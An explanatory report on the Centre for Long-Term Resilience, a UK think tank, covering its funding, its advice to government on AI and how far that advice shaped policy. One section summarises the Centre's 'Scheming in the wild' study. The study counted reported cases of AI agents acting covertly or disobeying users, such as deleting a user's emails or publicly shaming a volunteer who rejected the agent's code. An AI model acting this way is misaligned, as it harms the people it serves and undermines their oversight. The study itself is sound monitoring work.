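# How the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the UK government on AI

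## What the Centre is and what strategy it states

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR, or "the Centre") is an independent, non-profit think tank in London. It works on extreme risks, which its *About* page defines as high-impact threats with global reach. Examples include pandemics (natural or engineered with the help of AI), a growing handover of important decisions to AI systems, AI-driven threats to democracy, and major accidents from the use of AI in critical national infrastructure. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also meet the definition, but the Centre does not currently focus on them. Most of its effort goes into advising the UK government, and it gives much of that advice directly to the officials who write policy.

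### Who makes AI policy in the UK

Whitehall is a street in central London, and also a name for the government departments around it and the civil servants who staff them. Ministers head the departments. They are politicians, nearly all from one of the two Houses of Parliament, and the prime minister appoints and dismisses them. Civil servants are politically impartial and keep their jobs when an election brings another party to power. They research the options, draft the papers on which ministers decide, and carry out the decisions. Anyone outside government who wants to change a policy therefore has to persuade both the minister who will approve it and the official, sometimes quite a junior one, who will write the first draft.

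The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in February 2023, leads on AI, but other departments also have a role. The Ministry of Defence has its own AI strategy, and the Cabinet Office coordinates work across departments, including much of the planning for national emergencies. The Cabinet Office, 10 Downing Street and the Treasury make up the centre of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how the state works, argued in *Whitehall Monitor 2024* (2024) that this centre should be better able to help the prime minister set strategy and align priorities, policy and budgets. That weakness affects extreme risks more than most subjects. For example, a pandemic engineered with the help of AI would concern the health, science, defence and security departments all at once, but such a threat is not the main day-to-day work of any of them.

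Officials also have practical reasons to want outside help. They change posts often, so the person responsible for a technical subject may have worked on something unrelated a year earlier. *Tips for advancing GCR and food resilience policy*, a guide for advocates working on global catastrophic risks (GCR), reports policy experts' view that this turnover is one reason even a small outside team can be useful, because it can keep a subject on the agenda after the officials who first took it up have moved on. Few generalist officials have ever trained or tested a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the technology changes faster than a government can write a strategy. In a crisis, nobody has time to learn a field from scratch. A contributor who had led responses to cyber-attacks and soaring gas prices recalled, in a piece for UPEN, a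 network of universities that engage with policymakers, that ministers and officials were acutely aware at such moments that they needed evidence from beyond Whitehall.

### Founding, founders and growth

The Centre was incorporated on 11 November 2019 under its first name, Alpenglow Group Limited, according to the business-data site Endole. It is listed as a company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for British non-profits, which have no shareholders. A 2023 TIME profile of the Centre's then head of AI policy gave the founding year as 2020, which is reasonable as a first year of work. The Centre writes on its undated *About* page that it was "set up five years ago", which would suggest 2021 to someone reading it in 2026. That is too late, because by the time of the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* grant report, the Centre already had its present name and enough of a record for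 a funder to assess.

Both founders came from government. Angus Mercer, the chief executive, trained as a lawyer and sat on the senior management team of a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. He then joined the Department for International Development, the overseas aid ministry at the time. According to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, he was a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office and also head of external affairs. Sophie Dannreuther had worked across seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office and as a policy and partnerships officer at the aid ministry. According to her profile at the same institute, while in government she co-founded HIPE, a grassroots group that helps civil servants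 have more impact in their careers. Neither profile mentions a background in AI research. The founders brought knowledge of how a minister's office and a department run, and at first they relied on academics for technical knowledge.

In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund described the Centre's aim as connecting policymakers with researchers who study what matters most for the long-run future. The Centre had also looked a little into global development and animal welfare. The fund judged that the Centre had made good connections with both policymakers and researchers but was only beginning to see concrete results. It also questioned whether research on the long-term future would yield enough specific policy recommendations, without which the Centre's theory of change (how it expects its activities to achieve its aims) would stall.

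The Centre's first hires beyond its founders partly answered that doubt by giving it someone on its own staff to write AI proposals. In December 2021, in *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, it said that Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher who had already advised government bodies on AI, would become head of AI policy the following March. She was to lead both "the development of, and advocacy for" the Centre's main AI recommendations. The second recruit, Gabriella Overödder, was to manage the Centre's growth from two people to a planned six by the summer of 2022.

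The Centre's range of subjects narrowed as its staff grew. An older entry on the EA Forum gives its focus as AI, biosecurity and climate change. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good.) The Centre later replaced climate change with what it calls risk management, meaning how governments identify, assess and prepare for extreme risks of every kind. This third area supports the other two, because a weak system for ranking national risks will handle AI badly whatever advice an AI specialist gives. By June 2026 the stated mission was narrower still. An advertisement from that month gives it as resilience to "extreme AI and biological risks", though the Centre still has a Risk Management Unit, and describes the team as growing. A few months earlier, the Centre was recruiting two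 biosecurity policy managers and a more senior biosecurity specialist at the same time, which was more people than the whole organisation employed in its first two years.

### Who pays for it

Philanthropic grants pay for this growth. The earliest large sums came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Alpenglow Group Limited* (2026), a database record, lists a 2021 grant from the fund of $1,013,000. By June 2022 the fund had given more than $2.8 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave $100,000 in April 2021, which it called a preliminary grant. The same EA Forum entry cites the Centre's annual report for 2022 for two further gifts, over £1 million from a private foundation mainly interested in impact investing and poorer countries,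 and $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation.

In August 2023, Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their wealth to good causes, published a profile recommending the Centre to donors. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists the Centre, for work to improve UK policy on extreme risks by advising senior officials directly, but does not include the grant amount.

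The Centre announced the largest commitment in October 2024, in *New grant announcement and match fund now live*. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, would give it £4 million over three years. Open Philanthropy lists the grant under its own programmes on advanced AI and biosecurity, and describes it as general support, so the Centre decides how to spend it. The funder also promised to match donations from others pound for pound, up to £3 million. If the Centre used the whole match, it would receive £10 million in total, £7 million of it from Open Philanthropy.

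No government department or AI company is among these donors, so the Centre can fairly describe itself, as it does, as independent of the state it advises and the industry it wants the state to oversee. It is less independent of effective altruism. Several of its funders belong to that movement or share its priorities, and the Centre lists some of the movement's ideas among its inspirations, along with private-sector risk management and a concern for disaster victims that it connects with social justice.

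### The strategy in the Centre's own words

The Centre states its strategy in short passages across its website, annual reports and job advertisements. Together, these passages form an argument that begins with a fault in government and ends with a safer world.

"Prioritising the urgent over the important is a permanent feature of modern government," the Centre writes on its *About* page, and it traces its founding to that problem. Ministers who neglect this week's scandal face the consequences this week, but they will probably have left office before a once-in-a-generation catastrophe comes. The Centre compares resilience to an insurance policy and holds that "relatively small and inexpensive changes" would make extreme events less likely and improve the response to those that do occur. Founders Pledge's profile of the Centre adds a second cause, that governments often lack the expertise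 and resources that AI safety and biosecurity require. Good briefings will help officials who lack only knowledge, but officials who lack time need somebody to do part of the work.

The Centre says that it gives government expertise and the "extra hands" it needs, and that above all it wants to provide practical steps officials can act on. In the job described in its *Biosecurity Policy Manager* advertisement, which had a deadline in January 2026, about 60 per cent of the time goes to developing policy and about 25 per cent to dealing with officials and other outside contacts. The second share includes research that officials have asked for, provided the request is valuable and fits the Centre's own priorities. Without that condition, its staff would soon be busy with the same urgent business that the Centre exists to counterbalance. The Centre ranks its own projects by the size of the risk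 and by how important, neglected and tractable the work is, a test it takes from effective altruism.

Being non-partisan helps the Centre advise the government. When the UK's governing party changed in July 2024, an adviser whom the new ministers associated with the losing side would have had to start again. Civil servants, who must stay impartial, can also consult a non-partisan body with less risk of embarrassment.

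Next, officials and ministers have to adopt the proposals. Founders Pledge describes the goal as the adoption of policies that substantially reduce the risks from advanced technologies and allow a better response to extreme events. The Centre's *Annual Report 2022* page describes it more loosely as working with governments and other institutions to improve "governance, processes, and decision making". This wording also covers changes that are not policies, such as a better method for comparing risks, but it makes success harder to check because a department can improve its processes without publishing anything.

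The last step in the Centre's reasoning is that the UK can influence other countries. The Centre believes that the UK can play "an outsized role" in three ways: as a test-bed and trendsetter for national policy, as a convener of other countries, and as an ally of the United States and the European Union. The Bletchley Summit of November 2023, the first international summit on AI safety, is an example of convening. This step is especially important for AI because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so British rules that no other country copied would leave much of the danger in place. Yet the Centre gives this step the least support. It states its belief in British influence without explaining why the United States or the European Union would follow a British example. A reader can therefore accept the earlier steps and still doubt that good advice to the UK government does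 much for global resilience.

Since 2023 the Centre has also argued that now is an important time to act. On the page for its *2023 Annual Report*, published in November 2024, it described "a crucial window of opportunity" to shape the course of AI and biosecurity. It had used the same phrase a month earlier when it announced the Open Philanthropy grant.

### Where the public comes in

In these statements, the Centre explains what it does and why, without arguing that public campaigning through protest, petitions or mass membership would be mistaken or harmful. Some of its work also reaches beyond government. The first activity listed in the EA Forum entry is helping "decision-makers and the wider public" to understand extreme risks, and Founders Pledge counts "mainstreaming" such risks among politicians, think tanks and the media as one of the Centre's core activities. Staff in the biosecurity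 unit promote their recommendations through media outreach as well as in private. In 2023, when Whittlestone was spending much of her time advising officials, she also told TIME that oversight of AI companies should rest on more than "pinky promises".

The Centre still emphasises work with government and experts over public campaigning. It hopes to build a coalition of policymakers, academics, think tanks and private-sector risk experts, and its list leaves out campaign groups and voters. Even the media outreach described in the biosecurity job advertisement is aimed at government audiences. Candidates for that job also need to be able to keep a high level of confidentiality "when required", which is more useful in private meetings at a ministry than in a public campaign.

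## How advice is produced and delivered

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience starts work on advice when an official asks a question, when a department or parliamentary committee invites comments from outside experts, or when its own staff decide that a subject needs attention. The fullest record of what happens next is a log on the Centre's *Our Work* page. It covers policy work by all three of the Centre's units from March to May 2024, a busy period when the government was preparing for an AI summit in Seoul and the parties were preparing for a general election. The log is the Centre's own account, and it lists what staff delivered but not what officials did with that work.

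### Work for departments

Private briefings are the least documented form of the Centre's advice. In spring 2024 the Centre was advising policy teams across DSIT on "several aspects of frontier AI regulation", but the log contains no further detail. The Centre's biosecurity job advertisement gives a better idea of the routine work. Staff plan, attend and sometimes lead meetings with senior officials, suggest improvements to government strategies, and put officials in touch with leading specialists.

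A policy brief gives the official a document to work from. That spring the Centre completed one for DSIT on risk governance at frontier AI developers, or roughly, who inside a company is responsible for spotting dangers and who has the authority to act on them. The Centre intended it to inform future regulation and to improve the companies' own practice, which they could change without a new law. It also planned to publish the brief after final edits, which would let other experts criticise advice written for one department. Some advice is public from the start. In August 2023 the Centre and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers.

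Comments on a draft are narrower, but they reach officials while the text can still change. The Centre sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, with contributions from its AI and biosecurity specialists. The UK Government (2022, updated February 2024) describes chronic risks as enduring challenges that gradually erode the economy, society, way of life or national security, and gives AI as an example. In July 2025 it published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed together. The six commentaries probably fed into that work, but outsiders can't tell which sentences the Centre changed, if any, without comparing the drafts and the comments.

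The government has also planned to seek outside comment on its risk assessments more regularly. It promised a "systematic expert advisory programme" for the National Security Risk Assessment, its main internal ranking of threats. The Centre welcomed the programme as a guard against groupthink.

The Centre mentions workshops first when it describes its work for the government, but the log does not list any by name or date. The closest dated example is the period before the Bletchley Summit, when the UK Government held roundtables with think tanks, among many other events.

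### Ministers, Parliament and the opposition

Before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the Centre joined a roundtable on AI safety with Michelle Donelan, the DSIT Secretary of State, and Saqib Bhatti, one of her junior ministers. A guest at such a meeting may speak for only a few minutes and so can't explain a detailed proposal, but can prompt a minister to ask officials about it afterwards. The Centre also sent comments on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an expert review prepared for the same summit.

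Parliament offers a more public route. Select committees, which are groups of MPs or peers who examine the work of government, publish the evidence they receive and question witnesses in public. The government normally has to reply to their reports, so a recommendation that a committee adopts should get an answer, which a private briefing may never get. In November 2022, Whittlestone co-wrote a submission to the Commons Science and Technology Committee. According to the Centre's summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the Centre asked for a wider set of expert bodies to support regulators and find gaps in the rules. It also asked the government to consider regulation that cuts across sectors and anticipates extreme risks. On 27 March 2023, James Ginns, then head of risk management policy, gave evidence at the first session of the Joint Committee on the National Security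 Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023) inquiry. During the three months of the log, the Centre gave oral evidence to a Lords inquiry on engineering biology and written evidence to the Commons Public Accounts Committee on the government's own use of AI.

The Centre's staff also briefed representatives of Labour, then in opposition, on how a government should organise its risk management, and recommended a structure based on the "three lines" model. In that model, which large companies use, the managers who run an activity own its risks, a separate team sets standards and challenges them, and independent auditors check the work of both. Labour won the election that July. An opposition party has no department to carry out a proposal, but its future ministers have more time to consider one before they take office.

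During the same months, the Centre published an article on resilience in the left-wing political magazine *New Statesman* and a letter in the *Financial Times* about reforming the centre of government.

### Placements and staff moves

A placement in a department would bring the Centre closest to the work of government. The DSIT Fellowship for 2026/27 offers outside experts a twelve-month, part-time secondment to one of the department's policy teams, starting in autumn 2026. Fellows work beside civil servants, so they can also follow a policy between meetings.

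There is little evidence that Centre staff have done anything similar. *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*, given before the Bletchley Summit, said that the Frontier AI Taskforce had brought in talent from civil society and named the Centre as one source. The taskforce was the government team of AI experts that became the AI Safety Institute. Donelan's remark is good evidence that at least one person went from the Centre into government work, but it does not identify the person, the job or the length of stay. The description of the Centre as "embedded" therefore rests on this remark and on the Centre's general statement that it gives government "extra hands".

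The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, offers a better documented case. According to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, the institute hired the senior civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to the same job. The news site called this a potential loophole in the rules on former officials and described fears that the government was outsourcing AI policy. Nothing comparable has been reported about the Centre, but the case shows why the public has an interest in knowing who has worked inside a department and who employed them.

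### One report from start to finish

The Centre's report *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025, grew out of more than a year of proposals for incident reporting. In spring 2024 the Centre recommended the idea to the Public Accounts Committee and was drafting fuller proposals, which it had published by the middle of that year. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported the Centre's warning that DSIT might not know about failures including faults in public services that use AI, misuse of AI systems, and harm from AI companions and therapists.

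The 2025 report argued that the government lacked the legal powers to intervene in a crisis such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the Centre's director of AI policy and the report's author, told TIME that ministers would have to rely on laws 20 or 50 years old that Parliament never intended for this technology. In an emergency, they might need action within hours and find that the available levers were "not really attached to anything". Existing safeguards depended heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies, which the report called "imperfect and fragile".

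It made 34 proposals, which the Centre hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill. The most far-reaching were emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict public access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the framework behind these measures. The Centre modelled this framework on the UK's approach to biological security. The government would first obtain information about threats, then require known threats to be managed proportionately, rehearse a response with the leading companies, and hold strong powers for acute incidents. A published national AI Security Strategy would state who was accountable for all of this.

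Shaffer Shane presented the plan as a way to live with weak regulation of AI models. He told TIME that preparedness meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". This made the proposals easier for a British government to adopt, because the second Trump administration treated European-style rules on AI models as hostile to American business. It also limits what the proposals can achieve. An order to restrict access can work against a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model people have already downloaded.

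The Centre gave the report to TIME before publication and timed its release for the week of the Labour Party conference, when ministers, their advisers and political journalists gather in one place. Ministers do not have to respond to a think tank as they would to a select committee, and as of late 2026 the government does not appear to have published a response to the 34 proposals. The AI bill meant to include them has not appeared either.

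### Counting AI incidents in public

While it waited for a reporting law, the Centre began to collect incidents itself. It announced a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" on 2 February 2026 and published a paper the next day on how the UK should govern loss-of-control risk, according to a copy of its publications list in Longterm Wiki's *AI* entry. In April, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reported the main results, including a nearly fivefold rise in incidents over five months. The paper defined scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend, but it also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying a clear instruction.

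They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search returned about 3.4 million posts from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, cut these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, choosing the lower score when in doubt. A score of 5 required clear evidence that was easier to explain as scheming-related behaviour than as an ordinary error. That left 895 posts, and merging repeated accounts of the same event left 698 incidents. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

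To check the scoring, two human experts and nine models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. These results suggest that the ratings are consistent, but they are weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate, because the experts and the models were judging screenshots that somebody could have faked or misunderstood.

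Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI does not explain the result. Greater use of AI agents might explain it, since several models with more autonomy came out during those months. The researchers had no figure for how many interactions went as intended, and they acknowledged that the rise could reflect wider use or changed reporting habits instead of a greater tendency to scheme. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, a mark for cases where the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility in some doubt. None scored 9, and the only incident to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it.

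The observatory's later count, reported in Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), was more than 1,600 incidents for the year so far, including over 300 in July, almost double the June number. The month to 12 March had already produced 319, so June must have been well below the spring level, unless the method had changed. The summer figures therefore fit a fluctuating count better than a steady climb. That detail was lost as the story spread, and an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

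Despite these weaknesses, the work, unlike a briefing, lets critics test the claim that officials hear in private. The researchers published their scoring prompt, their rules for merging posts and a long list of limitations, and they needed neither classified material nor the cooperation of AI companies. The work also fills a gap in the 2025 proposals, because emergency powers are of little use if nobody notices the emergency in time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas an effective response may need information within hours.

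The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, funded the prototype and the paper through its Challenge Fund. The Centre otherwise relies on philanthropic funding. The Institute's funding creates a modest conflict of interest, because the paper recommends that AI safety institutes, including the funder, invest in more monitoring of the kind the Centre does.

### Where the method can break

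Job changes lead officials to want outside help, but they also remove the people who have received it. Donelan and Bhatti both left office within two months of the Seoul roundtable, when their party lost the election. The Centre's meetings with Labour were a sensible precaution, but the Labour government did not last long either. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* implementation report, published in July 2026, is already labelled as belonging to the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". Published reports and evidence to Parliament survive such changes better than conversations, because new officials can find them without knowing whom to ask.

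Confidential advice has a different weakness, because outsiders can't check it. Rival experts had no chance to correct any poor argument the Centre gave a DSIT team in 2024, and donors have only the Centre's word for any good one. Critics of insider work also suspect that advisers soften what they say to keep their access, which is hard to prove or refute when the advice is private.

The Centre also has to balance requests against its own agenda. By a rough count, half of the policy entries in the spring 2024 log are responses to other people's documents, inquiries or events, including the six commentaries, the two pieces of parliamentary evidence and the ministerial roundtable. Each was a chance to influence a decision already under way. The incident-reporting proposals, which led to the Centre's most ambitious AI work of the next two years, appear in the same log under "other ongoing projects".

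## What the record shows about its influence

The Centre's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what British AI policy would have been without the Centre, so any judgement has to rest on indirect evidence. Four questions help to assess that evidence. Did the advice come before the decision? Does the policy match the advice in detail, or only in its general direction? Does the government, or anyone else without a stake in the Centre's reputation, give the Centre credit? Who else was asking for the same thing?

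Think tanks usually find it hardest to show that their advice made a difference when other advisers recommended the same policy. If five organisations recommend a policy and the government adopts it, all five can truthfully report a success, though the policy might have gone ahead without any one of them. Judging influence by the public record is also a little unfair to advisers who work in private, because civil servants seldom name the people who helped them with a draft. The Centre may therefore have had influence that left no trace.

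### *Future Proof* and the National AI Strategy

In June 2021 the Centre published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which made five main recommendations to the government on AI. Three were for funding: £600,000 a year to track progress in AI research, £1.5 million a year for a scheme to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service, and £200,000 a year to stress-test computer and AI systems. The other two were to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and to change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so demanding that no system then in development would have met it. A separate chapter proposed £35 million a year of free computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful work. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther hoped the government would include extreme risks in the AI strategy it was already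 planning.

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* appeared three months later. In a short passage near the end, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board but does not share human aims. It promised to monitor AI progress more precisely and to assess long-term risks across departments, partly by evaluating the technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. *Future Proof* had covered progress tracking, expertise and computing power, so the subjects match well. But the commitments are weaker than the requests, because evaluating expertise is much easier than hiring it, and the passage includes no funding.

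Supporters of the Centre have cited the passage as proof of influence at the highest level. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the government credited the AI Council, an independent group of experts, with a "key role in reaching a National AI Strategy". The proposals had also reached Parliament before *Future Proof* came out. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, had suggested an AI observatory, the same scheme for specialists and the same pool of computing power. Ord attributed the costed proposals to experts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An Oxford researcher and the author of a book on existential risk, he had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office in his own right.

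Officials could therefore have heard these ideas without the Centre. It probably helped by turning them into costed proposals that a department could use, written with a spending review in mind, which is what an organisation set up to connect researchers with policymakers ought to do. The published texts do not show whether the passage would have read differently without that work.

### The Defence AI Strategy

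The case is stronger for the strategy that the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, because the Centre's head of AI policy saw some of it beforehand. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, a response published a week later, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and worked with the ministry on the institutions and practices it would need to reduce the risks. They welcomed several commitments that reflected their recommendations, including rigorous safety processes, international leadership on responsible use and new methods of testing. Founders Pledge, which funds the Centre and so has an interest in its success, also reports in its profile of the Centre that the strategy adopted many of the Centre's recommendations.

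The first commitment on the group's list was to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats". Those words had appeared in the National AI Strategy nine months earlier, so a defence official could have copied them. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) follows them with a new commitment to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise". This is probably the clearest trace of the Centre's kind of advice in any government text of the period, because a ministry that wanted to adopt AI "at pace and scale" had little reason of its own to bring up existential risk.

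*Future Proof* had less influence on more specific points. It called for a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, but the ministry promised that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for AI in those systems. Its request for a better definition of autonomous weapons also failed. According to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the committee found that the UK had no operational definition and saw no good reason for lacking one.

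The Centre also shares the credit with other organisations. Of the seven people who signed the 2022 response, Whittlestone was the only one from the Centre. Five worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which she had recently left, and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with roots in Oxford. The three organisations often worked together. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also published a joint response to a government review of the country's computing needs.

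The seven authors' other requests included a panel of advisers on extreme risks from military AI and a clearer division of responsibility for safety. Three years later, UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported that each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles for AI and to make sure that staff could escalate concerns. This partly met the request about responsibility and improved accountability, but an officer inside the organisation cannot provide the independent checks that the group had also wanted. After three years, it is also hard to attribute the change to one set of comments.

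### Requests and results at Bletchley

The government had already decided to hold the Bletchley Summit when Whittlestone published her hopes for it on 30 August 2023, but the agenda was still open. She wrote in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* that many details were "still in flux" and that she had been talking to people inside and outside government for a couple of months. The Centre was running workshops with RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, to gather wider expert opinion on policy proposals before the summit. The workshops covered the governance of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. This work gave the Centre a good chance to influence the preparations.

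She wanted to move from voluntary promises towards enforcement, with companies making detailed commitments that outsiders could verify. These would build on the looser commitments they had given the White House that summer. Several companies published safety policies before Bletchley, which at least gave critics a text to hold them to, but the policies were still voluntary. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reported that a review by 15 academics, led from Cambridge, had found the policies far from sufficient.

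She also asked governments to commit to reporting requirements for AI companies, which she thought were achievable and could begin while officials worked out other rules. If governments were not ready to agree on particular mechanisms, she wanted them to promise to regulate by a set date, such as the end of 2024. They made neither commitment at Bletchley. The UK government acknowledged in its summary that participants had raised "more ambitious policies" and would return to them at later summits in South Korea and France.

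The closest match was on state capacity. Whittlestone had wanted governments to develop the expertise to scrutinise AI models themselves. At Bletchley, a number of countries and leading developers agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release, including through AI safety institutes. Testing gives a government information it would otherwise have to take from the company on trust. An agreement to test is weaker than enforcement because it does not give anyone the power to stop a release.

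Whittlestone also feared that the summit would by default become a conversation between chief executives and national leaders, so she asked for independent experts and civil society to have a central role in both the preparations and the summit. Independent scientists gained an important role when governments backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher. Civil society seems to have fared worse, judging by an open letter described in Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), in which more than 100 signatories called for communities and workers to be included. The UK did not meet Whittlestone's last request, which was to present clear plans for its own AI regulation.

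The summit therefore reflected the Centre's concerns much better than the Centre's policies. It focused on frontier AI and catastrophic harm, as the Centre had wanted for years, but others wanted this too. A few days before the event, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, cited the intelligence services' warnings when he spoke of losing control of AI, according to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*.

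Experts disagreed about whether this focus was good. In comments published the next day by the University of Oxford (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said the summit was more like "a step in the wrong direction", because researchers had already spent a decade developing solutions to the harms of existing systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had signed the 2022 defence response with Whittlestone, was more hopeful. He thought the summit might have laid a foundation for safe development, but risked being "a flashy spectacle" if governments lost momentum. The lack of binding commitments partly supports both complaints.

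### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In a later progress report from the AI Safety Institute, he recalled that DSIT, the lead department, had just one AI researcher when he arrived, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was advising the Secretary of State on AI policy. By then, two years had passed since *Future Proof* asked for AI specialists across government, and a national strategy had promised to look into the matter, so the shortage counts against the larger claims about the paper's influence.

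Within a year of Hogarth's arrival, the team had more than 30 technical researchers. By then the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and, at the time of the Bletchley summit, turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Such rapid change after two slow years suggests a new cause, most obviously the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made ministers pay attention to a subject specialists had been raising for years.

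Many people were ready to advise those ministers. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 about a race to build "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, was both the prime minister's joint representative for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, roles that the UK government presented as a sign of coordination. In June 2023, the Tony Blair Institute proposed a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. GovAI surveyed experts about what AI companies should do to manage risks and shared the results with policymakers in the UK and the EU. *Our First Year*, the AI Safety Institute's own retrospective by Ilott and Leung, begins with the summit, a warning from the UK's cyber agency and an appeal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for governments to take the risks of AI seriously.

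The best evidence that the Centre contributed is Donelan's remark, in her speech before Bletchley, that the taskforce had recruited talent from it. She was the minister in charge and had no obvious reason to flatter a small think tank, so her remark deserves some weight. But it is about recruitment, and does not suggest that the Centre proposed the taskforce, designed it or persuaded Sunak to make it a permanent institute. The workshops with the Office for AI may have helped with any of these, but nothing published connects them.

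Jade Leung's career is weaker evidence of the Centre's influence than it can appear. In 2021 she was one of three contributors to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, which set out the Centre's first AI recommendations. At the time she was also a board member of the Centre and an adviser on governance and policy at OpenAI. She joined the taskforce in October 2023 and went on to hold two of the most important AI posts in government, as the institute's chief technology officer and later as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

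But Leung's work at OpenAI and her earlier research on AI governance are enough to explain why the government wanted her, and there is no sign that the Centre arranged either appointment. She was also a source of the Centre's early ideas on AI, so if she later acted on similar ideas in office, she may have been following her own views rather than the Centre's. Evidence of the Centre's influence might be a memo in which she adopted a proposal it had developed after she left its board, or an official's account of the Centre changing her mind.

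Her career does show that the Centre belongs to a small network whose members move between universities, companies, think tanks and the state. Whittlestone and Markus Anderljung, the two other contributors to that chapter, both signed the defence response a year later. Belonging to such a network makes it easier to get a meeting. It also makes influence harder to measure, because people who trained together and read one another's drafts will often give the government the same advice.

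### Laws on frontier AI

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's work on legislation has produced fewer visible results. In February 2024 it published a response to the government's latest plans for AI regulation. Labour then won the July election after promising binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. The Centre had briefed the party in opposition and was already advising DSIT on rules for frontier AI, so it was about as well placed as an outside adviser could be. More than two years later, under a different Labour prime minister, the government has still not introduced a bill to regulate them.

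Andy Burnham's government now wants an international agreement on AI before it legislates at home. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the government's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that domestic legislation will have to wait for the international negotiations.

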